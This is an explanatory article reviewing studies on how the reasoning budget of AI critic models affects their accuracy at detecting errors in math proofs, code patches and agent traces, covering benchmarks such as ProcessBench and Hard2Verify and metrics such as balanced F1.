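# How a critic model's reasoning budget affects its accuracy at finding errors

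## The task, the budget and the scores

A critic model is a language model that reads a problem and a solution and judges whether the solution's steps are correct. Researchers use critics to grade mathematical proofs, to filter bad examples out of training data, and to provide the reward when they train other models by trial and error. Checking only the final answer is easier, but it misses many errors. When Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a test for critics, human experts found a wrong step in 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest problems.

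Before they answer, most current critics write a chain of thought in which they redo calculations and try out objections. The reasoning budget is the amount of computation a critic may use on one solution. People usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates one at a time. A larger budget costs more money and takes more time, and researchers disagree about how much it improves accuracy.

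### What a critic reads and returns

A model was asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 4 or 6. It produced the following solution, with its steps numbered from 0.

- Step 0: 100 ÷ 4 = 25, so there are 25 multiples of 4.
- Step 1: 6 × 16 = 96, so there are 16 multiples of 6.
- Step 2: A number that is a multiple of both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24. There are 4 of these: 24, 48, 72 and 96.
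- Step 3: 25 + 16 − 4 = 37. The answer is 37.

Step 2 is wrong. The least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12, so the overlap consists of the 8 multiples of 12, and the answer is 33. In step-error identification, a critic names the first wrong step, so here it should return 2. If a solution has no mistakes, it should return −1.

If the critic returns −1 for the solution above, it has accepted a flawed solution, which is called a missed error. If someone corrects step 2 and the critic still objects to a step, it has raised a false alarm. The critic can also return 3 if it notices that 37 is wrong but doesn't find the step where the error began. That answer scores zero in step-error identification, so a low score on flawed solutions can come from errors the critic didn't notice or errors it placed at the wrong step.

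Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because the steps after it can be hard to judge. Step 3, for example, does correct arithmetic on a number that should not be there, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call it correct. Their guidelines describe four kinds of error: mathematical (wrong calculations or misapplied formulas), logical (invalid deductions or unwarranted assumptions), conceptual (misunderstandings of an idea or of the problem), and completeness (missing conditions or justifications). The human experts did not have to sort errors into these kinds, because they are too hard to tell apart. Step 2 above, for instance, could count as mathematical or conceptual. Completeness errors are especially awkward for a critic, because how much justification a step needs is partly a matter of taste.

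### The two main tests

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four public collections, which range from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to Olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution, with a reference solution at hand. If the first three experts disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth until three agreed. They discarded the solution if three never did, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The remaining set has 2,221 flawed solutions and 1,179 correct ones. It probably has fewer borderline cases than a critic would meet in ordinary use, though some labels are still wrong.

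The test is still in use, for instance in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), but it has become easy for strong models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, already scored 87.9 out of 100 on it.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out to build a harder benchmark. They took 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, most of which require a proof, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of 2025, solve them. After filtering, 200 solutions remained, containing 1,860 steps in total. A team of 52 annotators labelled every step. The first pass alone took an average of 90 minutes per solution, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong.

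The labelling rule is stricter than the one most teachers use. A step that rests on an earlier mistake counts as wrong even if its own logic is sound, so steps 2 and 3 in the example above would both be labelled wrong. A step that invokes a theorem without meeting its conditions also counts as wrong. Because later steps inherit earlier mistakes, errors come in runs. The published rates imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain a mistake, with an average of about five wrong steps each. A critic that misses the first mistake in a solution may also miss all the steps that depend on it.

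Critics face three tasks on Hard2Verify. In the step-level task, the critic gives a yes or no for every step. The response-level task uses the same answers but scores only the critic's verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. In the third task, step-error identification, the critic must find the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench. GPT-5 scored 85.8, 89.5 and 69.7 on the three. It recognised 94% of the flawed solutions as flawed, but when Pandit and colleagues asked it for the first wrong step, it named the right one in only 63% of them. A Hard2Verify score therefore means little without the name of the task. The form of the question also affects the score. On first errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 when the researchers asked directly for the step number and 62.8 when they asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "no".

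### Why plain accuracy misleads

The share of items that the critic gets right is a poor score when most of the items are wrong, as they are in collections of hard proofs. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared several models with human graders on a sample of 200 Olympiad proofs, of which the humans had failed 71.5%. A judge that failed every proof would agree with the humans 71.5% of the time. The best model agreed with them 87.5% of the time, only 16 percentage points more.

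Balanced F1 deals with this by measuring accuracy separately on correct and on wrong items and then taking the harmonic mean of the two. If $a$ is the share of correct items that the critic accepts and $b$ is the share of wrong items that it catches, then

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

Suppose a critic accepts 95% of correct items and catches 40% of wrong ones. Its balanced F1 is 2 × 0.95 × 0.40 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.56. A second critic accepts 90% and catches 70%, which gives 2 × 0.90 × 0.70 ÷ 1.60, or about 0.79. An ordinary average would give them 0.675 and 0.80. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower rate, so a critic that misses many errors scores poorly even if it accepts nearly every correct item.

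Suppose the second critic is asked only whether each solution is correct, on a set with the same make-up as Hard2Verify: 42 correct solutions and 158 flawed ones. It would judge about 148 of the 200 correctly, or 74%. A critic that rejects every solution would judge 158 correctly, or 79%, so its plain accuracy would be higher even though its balanced F1 is zero.

Real models more often make the opposite mistake and pass flawed solutions. When asked to find the first error in each Hard2Verify solution, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, correctly passed 97.6% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 1.3% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 2.5 out of 100. Pandit and colleagues found that weak critics generally mark nearly every step as correct.

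Two critics with the same balanced F1 can have opposite faults, so when a study reports the two accuracies separately, they are more informative than the combined figure. The score expected from random guessing also depends on the task. Pandit and colleagues treat it as 50, which is right for yes-or-no verdicts. Guessing which of nine steps contains an error succeeds much less often, so a score of 40 in step-error identification can reflect real skill.

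Small tests are noisy as well. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the step-level task of Hard2Verify and reported 95% confidence intervals. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, plus or minus 2.8 points, and the margins for other single models ranged from about 3 to 7 points. With the prompt that Pandit and colleagues had used, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3. An apparent two-point gain from a larger budget on 200 solutions could easily be luck, unless the study repeated its runs or compared the two budgets item by item.

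### Which outcome is "positive"

The original papers use "positive" in different ways. Pandit and colleagues call a correct step "positive", so their true positive rate is the share of correct steps that the critic accepts. Wang and colleagues use the same 200 solutions but treat an error as the positive outcome, so their recall is the share of wrong steps that the critic catches. Grayzel uses "false positive" for a proof that the judge passed but the human failed. Under the convention in *Reasoning Jury*, the term would mean the opposite mistake, a sound step that the critic flagged.

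Balanced F1 stays the same after the swap, because its formula treats the two numbers it combines alike. Precision changes, and so does the ordinary F1 score of statistics, which combines precision with recall. ProcessBench calls balanced F1 "F1". From here on, "missed error" and "false alarm" keep the same meaning, whatever word the original paper used. In the worked example, the first critic misses 60% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct items, while the second misses 30% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of correct items.

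### Ways to enlarge the budget

There are five common ways to give a critic more computation, and they do different things.

The simplest way to increase a critic's reasoning budget is to raise the cap on the number of tokens it may generate, but this has no effect on a critic that finishes before reaching the cap. In Grayzel's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting, with output capped at 32,000 tokens. Doubling the cap would have made no difference for a typical proof, so a study that reports only its cap doesn't show how much reasoning its critics did. The cap does matter for the unusual run that reaches it. OpenAI's documentation warns that such a run is returned marked "incomplete", possibly with no visible answer, and that the customer still pays for the tokens. In Grayzel's study, under 2% of calls failed to return a usable score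 at the first attempt, some of them because the reasoning had exceeded the cap.

A higher effort setting works on the model's behaviour instead. The developer offers levels such as low, medium and high, and the model tends to think longer at the higher ones. When Grayzel moved Gemini from default to high, its reasoning grew from about 2,400 tokens to about 10,400. *Effort*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* also presents the levels as relative guidelines. (For its earlier models, Google had customers set a number of tokens, which according to Google Cloud acted as an upper limit.) At any given level, OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks.

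"High" at one company is therefore a different amount of thinking from "high" at another, and Grayzel cautions against comparing settings across providers for this reason. The same label can also mean different amounts on two models from one company. Anthropic tells customers that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5. The sound comparison is between two settings of the same model, counting the tokens each one uses.

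Forced continuation is a cruder method. When the critic is about to stop, the software replaces the stop with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let's verify again", and the model continues from there. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique in *s1* for models that solve problems and called it "budget forcing". Their method also includes the reverse, cutting the thinking off at a chosen length. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) separates the two, which matters for reading any graph of accuracy against budget. If a curve rises because the researchers cut the model short at low budgets, it shows that interrupting the thinking hurts accuracy, but not whether thinking past the natural stopping point helps.

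Repeated checks increase the total budget without changing the budget for each run. The researcher runs the critic several times on the same solution and combines the verdicts. Suppose that three of eight runs on the multiples problem return "step 2" and the other five return "no error". A majority vote takes the most common verdict and accepts the solution, while an any-flag rule rejects it because at least one run reported an error. On the same runs, the any-flag rule misses at most as many errors as the majority vote and raises at least as many false alarms, so the choice between them depends on which mistake is worse. Repeated runs can also be easy to overlook in published tables. In their main comparison, Zheng and colleagues used a majority vote over eight runs for most of the open models but a single run for o1-mini, so the budgets were unequal.

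In stepwise checking, the critic gets a separate call for each step or passage, which means four calls for the example above and about nine for an average solution in Hard2Verify. Total compute therefore grows with the length of the solution. The step-level task of Hard2Verify differs from stepwise checking because it asks for a list of verdicts in a single call, so the critic divides its reasoning in that call among all the steps. The methods can also be combined, and *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tests stepwise checking together with a majority vote.

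The process reward model, an older kind of checker, is trained to score each step of a solution. In its classic form it writes out no reasoning before scoring, so it has no reasoning budget to increase, and the argument about budgets doesn't apply to it. Zheng and colleagues tested existing open models of this kind on ProcessBench, and the models' average scores ranged from about 27 to 42, well below the best critics. A later one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reached 78.3 there, but Pandit and colleagues found that it scored only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

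Some researchers, including Pandit and colleagues, hold that longer thinking makes a critic much better at finding errors. Pandit and colleagues found that their critics improved as the effort setting rose. Others find that accuracy stops improving after a moderate amount of thinking and can even fall with more. Still others would divide the same tokens among several short checks and combine the verdicts.

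## The case that longer thinking finds more errors

### Turning up the effort on Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues tested this view by changing only the effort setting, which can be low, medium or high, on three OpenAI models. These were GPT-5 and two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each model judged every step in Hard2Verify. Between low and high effort, balanced F1 rose from 59.69 to 70.93 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.46 to 74.64 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5's score rose by 12.3% in relative terms to 85.83, which implies a score of about 76.4 at low effort.

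The gains of 11 and 13 points are large. They exceed the margins of error that Wang and colleagues calculated for single models on this task, which were at most about 7 points. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B also beat gpt-oss-120B at low effort by more than nine points, although the larger model has about six times as many parameters.

The effort test gives only the combined score, but the extra thinking almost certainly reduced missed errors. At high effort, gpt-oss-120B accepted 94.5% of the correct steps and caught 61.7% of the wrong ones. If it also accepted at least 90% of the correct steps at low effort, its score of 61.46 there means it caught only 44% to 47% of the wrong ones. If it instead caught just as many errors at low effort, it must have rejected nearly 40% of the correct steps. That is hard to believe, because none of the 23 language models that Pandit and colleagues tested as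 critics rejected more than 16% of them.

Two things make the gain look bigger than it is. First, Balanced F1 combines accuracy on correct steps with accuracy on wrong steps, and it rises quickly when the lower of the two improves. On a plain average, gpt-oss-120B would have gained about 8 points instead of 13, assuming its accuracy on correct steps stayed the same. Second, wrong steps in Hard2Verify tend to follow one another in the same solution. The model caught roughly 115 to 135 more of them at high effort, but at about five per flawed solution, these could come from fewer than thirty solutions.

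### Why weak critics miss errors

In Pandit and colleagues' comparison of critics, accuracy on correct steps was high throughout and rose towards 100% as the critics got weaker, while accuracy on wrong steps fell sharply. GPT-5 accepted 94% of correct steps and caught 79% of wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97.5% and caught 44%, and GPT-4.1 accepted 98% and caught 14%. A critic like GPT-4.1 can therefore improve almost only by catching more errors.

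The plot compares different models, each at its highest effort setting. It shows where a critic could improve, but not that longer thinking would produce the improvement. For that, Pandit and colleagues offer an explanation: checking a solution is sequential work, because the critic has to examine each step in the light of the steps before it. A critic with more tokens can give each step a proper examination, and one with few tokens has to rush. As support they point out that majority votes among low-effort runs of gpt-oss-20B did not come close to a single high-effort run. (A longer budget may also help in a simpler way, by letting the critic solve the problem itself and compare.)

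Two of their examples show errors that a careless check can miss. In a solution to a problem from the 2023 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were equal everywhere but proved it for only one input. The human annotators rejected the step, since different polynomials can agree at one point. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the gap. On a 2024 shortlist problem, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a number as a whole number plus a remainder and began a proof by cases. It covered odd whole numbers but skipped a branch where the whole number was even. Seed-OSS-36B accepted that step too.

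Neither error takes advanced mathematics to spot. The critic has to check at that step whether the argument covers every case, and extra thinking should leave room for that. However, Pandit and colleagues ran their reasoning models at the maximum level available, so Seed-OSS-36B probably made these mistakes with a large budget, which doesn't guarantee that a critic will make the right check.

A critic may also need a certain level of mathematical ability before extra thinking helps. In the plot, the ranking of critics roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges, and found that better solvers were generally better judges. On problems of medium difficulty, judging ability rose roughly linearly with solving ability, but on hard problems it improved only above a threshold. Errors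 by strong solvers were also harder to detect than errors by weak ones. Hard2Verify combines hard problems with strong solvers, so a weak critic may gain little from a longer budget there.

### Code review, computer use and bug hunting

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each review the same 90 patches (proposed changes to a program) at low, medium and high effort. AI agents had written the patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the project's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewer could read the code and run tests before accepting or rejecting a patch, so a higher effort setting led to more checking as well as more thinking.

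All three models missed fewer errors at high effort than at low. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. Sonnet's rate fell from 65% to 49%, and Haiku's from 78% to 51%. Every model was given the same patches at each level, so differences in patch difficulty don't explain the drop. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted only one that it had caught. The counts were 12 and 3 for Sonnet, and 16 and 1 for Haiku. False alarms changed little for Opus and Sonnet, at two or three of the 35 correct patches. Haiku raised two at low effort, seven at medium and four at high.

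At low effort Opus sometimes skipped thinking, and every review without thinking ended in acceptance. This fits the idea that a critic that doesn't look closely will approve by default. Skipped thinking explains only a small part of the missed errors, though, since Opus accepted 37 wrong patches at low effort and only 6 of them without thinking. Shen and colleagues also had Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the models under test, compare the reviewers' objections with the known defects. Most rejections of wrong patches named the real defect, and there were more of these rejections at higher effort. The reviewers had apparently found more errors and not just rejected more patches, although no person checked the comparison.

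The study's weak point is its labels. For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so a reviewer that accepted them may have been right. Without those patches, Opus's rate of missed errors still falls by 22 percentage points from low to high effort. However, only 23 wrong patches remain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 44 points to a rise of 1.

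In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of settings on a task closer to step checking. The critic reads the record of an AI agent operating a computer, often over hundreds of steps. For each step, it identifies the agent's subgoal and judges whether the subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Human annotators had labelled the same steps. The researchers ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna from largest to smallest, at six settings from no reasoning to "max". Sol's average score rose from 74.8 to 82.0 as its output grew from about 2,100 tokens per task to about 12,000. Most of the improvement came from its score for judging completion, which rose from 67.8 to 94.3.

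More thinking did not always help. Terra scored lower at low, medium and high effort than with no reasoning, and beat its no-reasoning score only at the second-highest setting. On feasibility, Sol's score fell from 67.5 with no reasoning to 61.9 at max effort. Human annotators marked 15.3% of the feasibility judgments "not feasible". Sol marked 9.7% that way without reasoning and only 5.1% at max effort, so it became more lenient as it thought longer. The account of missed errors predicts the opposite, although feasibility is also one of the labels the annotators agreed on least.

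A critic can also search for errors without a finished argument to follow. In *PROBE* (2026), Paina, Müller and colleagues had AI agents look for bugs in 20 software projects, then counted how many of 2,457 known bugs the agents found. The projects' maintainers had fixed these bugs over the following 18 months. GPT-5.6 Luna found 5.3% of them at low effort and 17.3% at "xhigh", the highest setting tested. It also filed more than three times as many reports at xhigh, and the share that matched a known bug stayed at about 7%. Most of the unmatched reports were probably real bugs too, since a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample of them drawn from nine models.

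The table gives the scores at each setting. The balanced F1 scores for code review are calculated from the published counts of accepted and rejected patches. The computer-use score is an average of four F1 scores, and the bug-hunting score is the percentage of known bugs found, so scores are comparable only within a row or a task.

| Task | Critic | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
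| Code review | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 48.6 | 67.6 | 69.1 | – | – |
| Code review | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 50.6 | 55.7 | 65.4 | – | – |
| Code review | Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 35.4 | 50.0 | 63.2 | – | – |
| Computer use | GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Computer use | GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 80.9 |
| Computer use | GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.0 | 70.6 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
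| Bug hunting | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 11.4 | 16.9 | 20.8 | – | – |
| Bug hunting | GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 5.3 | 7.6 | 13.0 | 17.3 | – |

All eight rows end higher than they begin. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in science. They gave models two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one with a planted design flaw, and asked which was sounder. Every model whose reasoning effort they varied did better with more effort.

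### Thinking switched on and off

Many studies compare a judge that thinks before answering with one that answers at once. If the two are different models, their training differs too, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of budget. On Hard2Verify's step-level task, for example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.3 and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, scored 24.7. These scores don't show how much of the 50-point gap comes from the extra tokens and how much from o3's training.

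Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because users can switch thinking on or off in the same model. But this only compares thinking with no thinking, so it can't show whether a long chain of thought is better than a moderate one.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. They showed every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first response could not affect the result. On the reasoning questions, thinking raised accuracy from 51.5% to 70.3% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, from 65.8% to 86.9% for the 1.7-billion model and from 77.1% to 96.1% for the 4-billion model. Thinking took 2.5 to 4.3 times as much computation. On safety questions, it made almost no difference to the two smaller models and raised the largest model's accuracy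 by 3.5 points, from 84.2% to 87.7%. A written list of criteria helped more on these questions, raising the largest model's accuracy to 95.3% without any thinking.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the same division with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Across three collections of paired responses, thinking improved judgments mainly in mathematics and coding, while judgments about safety and factual knowledge improved little or got worse. In the individual cases the researchers read, thinking helped when the verdict depended on an explicit check, such as checking an intermediate step. It was wasted when the better response was obvious, and did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. Checking a proof consists almost entirely of explicit checks, so these results are encouraging for critics, although a judge can pick the better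 of two responses without finding the fault in the worse one.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, gave models a task closer to a critic's. They planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, and asked the models to copy out each faulty sentence and name the type of error. Thinking raised the ordinary F1 score from 17.4 to 40.0 for Qwen3-8B and from 27.2 to 43.2 for Qwen3-14B.

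The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. On mistakes of financial reasoning, such as a growth figure that contradicts a table, Qwen3-14B found 17.0% of the errors without thinking and 22.6% with it, while the share of its error reports that were correct rose from 16.3% to 40.7%. Without thinking, the model flagged many sentences and was usually wrong. So thinking can correct a critic that flags too much as well as one that flags too little.

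The same study shows how much training matters. A reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from Qwen3-8B scored 23.3, far below the 40.0 that Qwen3-8B itself scored with thinking on. GPT-4o, which doesn't think before it answers, scored highest, at 48.3.

### How much a strong critic can gain

GPT-5, which started 15 points higher than gpt-oss-120B on Hard2Verify, gained about 9 points from higher effort, while gpt-oss-120B gained 13. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their comparisons, where thinking improved larger models' verdicts less because those models already judged well without it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a related result for consistency. When the researchers stopped judges from writing an explanation before the verdict, weaker models often became much less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few of the strongest held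 steady or improved slightly. Strength isn't the only factor, however. Grayzel reports that effort helps some models and not others, with gpt-oss-120B gaining a lot as a grader of proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro gaining nothing.

Longer thinking can help a strong critic as much as a weaker one, even when it adds fewer points. On Hard2Verify, higher effort closed about 40% of GPT-5's distance to a perfect score, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120B and 28% for gpt-oss-20B.

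Some strong critics still miss many errors at high effort. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues ran every model at high effort, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 on the steps of Hard2Verify, about ten points below GPT-5.4. Of the steps it flagged, 82% did contain errors, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

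## The case that the gains soon level off

### Four times the thinking, the same score

The clearest example of extra thinking that brought no improvement comes from Grayzel, who used proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 attempts by AI models at Olympiad-style problems, each graded from 0 to 7 by an expert. A judge read the problem, a correct reference solution and an attempt, then graded the attempt. Grayzel counted a 6 or 7 as a pass and measured how often the judge and the expert agreed on pass or fail.

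Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human on 84.0% of 200 proofs at both its default setting and high effort, although high effort used about four times as many reasoning tokens. Ten verdicts changed between the two runs. Since the agreement rate stayed the same, five of the changes were improvements and five were new mistakes. With ten changes in 200 proofs, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit but not one of 10 points.

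By contrast, the open model gpt-oss-120B agreed with the human graders on 72% of another 200 proofs from the same collection at minimal effort and 84% at the highest setting. That gain is far larger than chance would produce, since four runs at one setting ranged only from 82.9% to 87.5%.

A judge that failed every proof without reading it would score 71.5% on Gemini's sample and, judging by the pass rates for the rest of the collection, 68.5% on gpt-oss-120B's. At minimal effort, gpt-oss-120B beat this baseline by only about 3.5 points, and at the highest effort by about 15.5. Gemini beat its baseline by 12.5 points at both settings.

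Grayzel attributes the contrast to the models, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that accuracy rises steeply over the first few thousand tokens and then levels off for both. Gemini's default setting already included 2,400 tokens of reasoning, so its comparison may have begun after the steep rise, while the one for gpt-oss-120B began before most of that rise. Testing Gemini at lower settings would help distinguish the two explanations.

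### Proofs without a reference solution

Grayzel's judges could compare each attempt with a correct proof, so they had less mathematics to work out for themselves. Working out the mathematics may be one of the tasks for which a critic needs a long chain of thought. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) withheld the reference solution in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 at low and high effort, along with four smaller open models, on three collections of graded Olympiad proofs, including IMO-GradingBench. Each model judged the proofs three times under each of three prompts. The score was balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of a critic's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on wrong ones.

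Gemini at low effort had the highest average, 87.7%. The averages for Gemini at high effort and for GPT-5.2 at both settings appear only as points on a chart, and none is above 87.7%. So Gemini again gained nothing from high effort, this time compared with its low setting rather than its default.

The result for GPT-5.2 is harder to interpret because the average covers all three prompts. One prompt demands a strict step-by-step evaluation, and it led the models to reject many correct proofs. It lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3%, the largest drop of any model. Yet on a subset of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, GPT-5.2 at high effort was the best of the models. On the full benchmark, it missed the errors in only 5% of the flawed proofs, compared with 14% for Gemini at low effort. GPT-5.2 at high effort already seems to grade severely, and a prompt that demands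 more severity makes it reject too many correct proofs. Whether high effort appears worthwhile can therefore depend on the prompt.

Higher effort did make the verdicts more repeatable. For every model Naik and colleagues tested, the share of proofs on which all three runs gave the same verdict rose with effort. But repeatability can rise a lot without any gain in accuracy. Suppose one critic has an 85% chance of being right on each proof, independently each time it runs. All three of its verdicts will match on 0.85³ + 0.15³, or about 62%, of the proofs. A second critic is right every time on the same 85% of the proofs and wrong every time on the other 15%. It is also 85% accurate, but its verdicts always match. More thinking may move a critic from the first case towards the second. A single run would then give a more repeatable verdict, but running the critic again would expose fewer of its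 mistakes.

When Naik and colleagues raised the smaller open models' reasoning effort on a sample of 400 proofs, both accuracy and repeatability improved. This agrees with Grayzel's finding that gpt-oss-120B, one of the four models, benefited from more effort while Gemini did not.

### One-word verdicts from small judges

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, cut the budget much further. They tested small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of whether a solution is correct. They ran thirteen of these judges at two budgets. With a limit of 10 tokens, the judge gave a one-word verdict, and with 8,192 tokens, it reasoned first.

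The quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges on mathematics, while reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general tasks, which included commonsense questions. The largest gain for a capable judge came on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy there from 71.4% to 94.6%.

Laddha and colleagues attribute the split to the kind of task, not the judge's ability, but their figures for mathematics suggest that ability also matters. The table shows each judge's accuracy averaged over the three mathematics collections (GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH), ordered by quick score.

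| Judge | 10 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 38.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.3 | 89.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 84.6 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3 | 91.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5 | 86.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| Phi-4 | 95.9 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4 | 93.8 |
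| Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | 94.1 |

Reasoning raised the accuracy of every judge that started below 90% and lowered it for every judge that started above 94%. A judge that is already right 96% of the time can gain at most four percentage points from reasoning longer, and it can lose more than that.

The quick judges scored so high because the task was easy. The prompt included the correct answer, and for mathematics a worked solution too. The quick judges were told to look only at the final answer, so they had to compare two numbers or expressions, which takes very little reasoning. The longer prompt had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of budget. It also covers only two budgets, so it can't show whether a few hundred tokens would have done better than either.

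Laddha and colleagues counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was correct. A judge that reasoned carefully, found a wrong step in a solution with the right answer and rejected it would therefore lose a point, even though a critic should reject such a solution. Some of the apparent harm from reasoning could come from these cases.

The same model can gain from thinking when it has no answer to compare with. Qwen3-4B gained 19 points on the reasoning questions in Jayarao and colleagues' test, but lost 2.5 points in *SLMJury*, where it had the answer. *SLMJury* is good evidence that long reasoning is wasted when a judge only has to match answers, but weak evidence about whether it helps a judge find the first wrong step in a proof.

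One of its observations does carry over. Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus when it reasoned at length, and its mistakes clustered on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. Laddha and colleagues report that the judge followed the solver's chain of thought, accepted plausible intermediate steps and reached the wrong verdict, even though the prompt included the correct answer.

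Naik and colleagues describe a similar failure in a larger model on harder material. In one case, gpt-oss-120B repeated a proof's invalid combination of inequalities and approved the proof. In another, the proof lacked a key justification, and the model made one up and passed the proof. A critic that can fill a gap may therefore fail to report it. It can use extra tokens for this kind of repair as easily as for checking, so a longer chain of thought isn't necessarily more critical.

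### Errors that survive the highest effort

A strong critic at its highest reasoning setting still misses a large share of errors in advanced mathematics. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems in *AdvancedMathBench*. Experts with PhD-level training judged whether each proof was valid and, if not, located the first fatal error. They distinguished fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. The collection favours difficult cases because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which an AI checker's verdict varied across runs.

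They ran GPT-5.5 at its two highest effort settings, high and xhigh. Some rejections were correct but for the wrong reason, so a second model compared the critic's explanation with the experts' analysis. The lower half of the table counts a verdict only if the explanation matched that analysis.

| GPT-5.5 on 888 proofs | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| Invalid proofs rejected | 73.8% | 73.3% |
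| Balanced F1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Valid proofs accepted, with a sound explanation | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| Invalid proofs rejected, for the right reason | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| Balanced F1, with the explanation | 63.6 | 64.9 |

At xhigh, GPT-5.5 accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs, and for only 55% of them did it both reject the proof and give the right reason. The step up from high to xhigh made no difference to the plain verdicts and added 1.3 points once the explanation counted. (The comparison doesn't cover lower settings, so the model may have gained a good deal on the way up to high.)

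When GPT-5.5 had to write proofs itself, raising its reasoning effort from high to xhigh increased its score from 53.3 to 64.5 on the undergraduate problems and from 46.1 to 48.9 on the doctoral problems. The model became clearly better at proving undergraduate mathematics but remained about as good a critic as before. This counts against a simple version of the argument for longer thinking, in which a critic improves because it can solve more of the problem itself.

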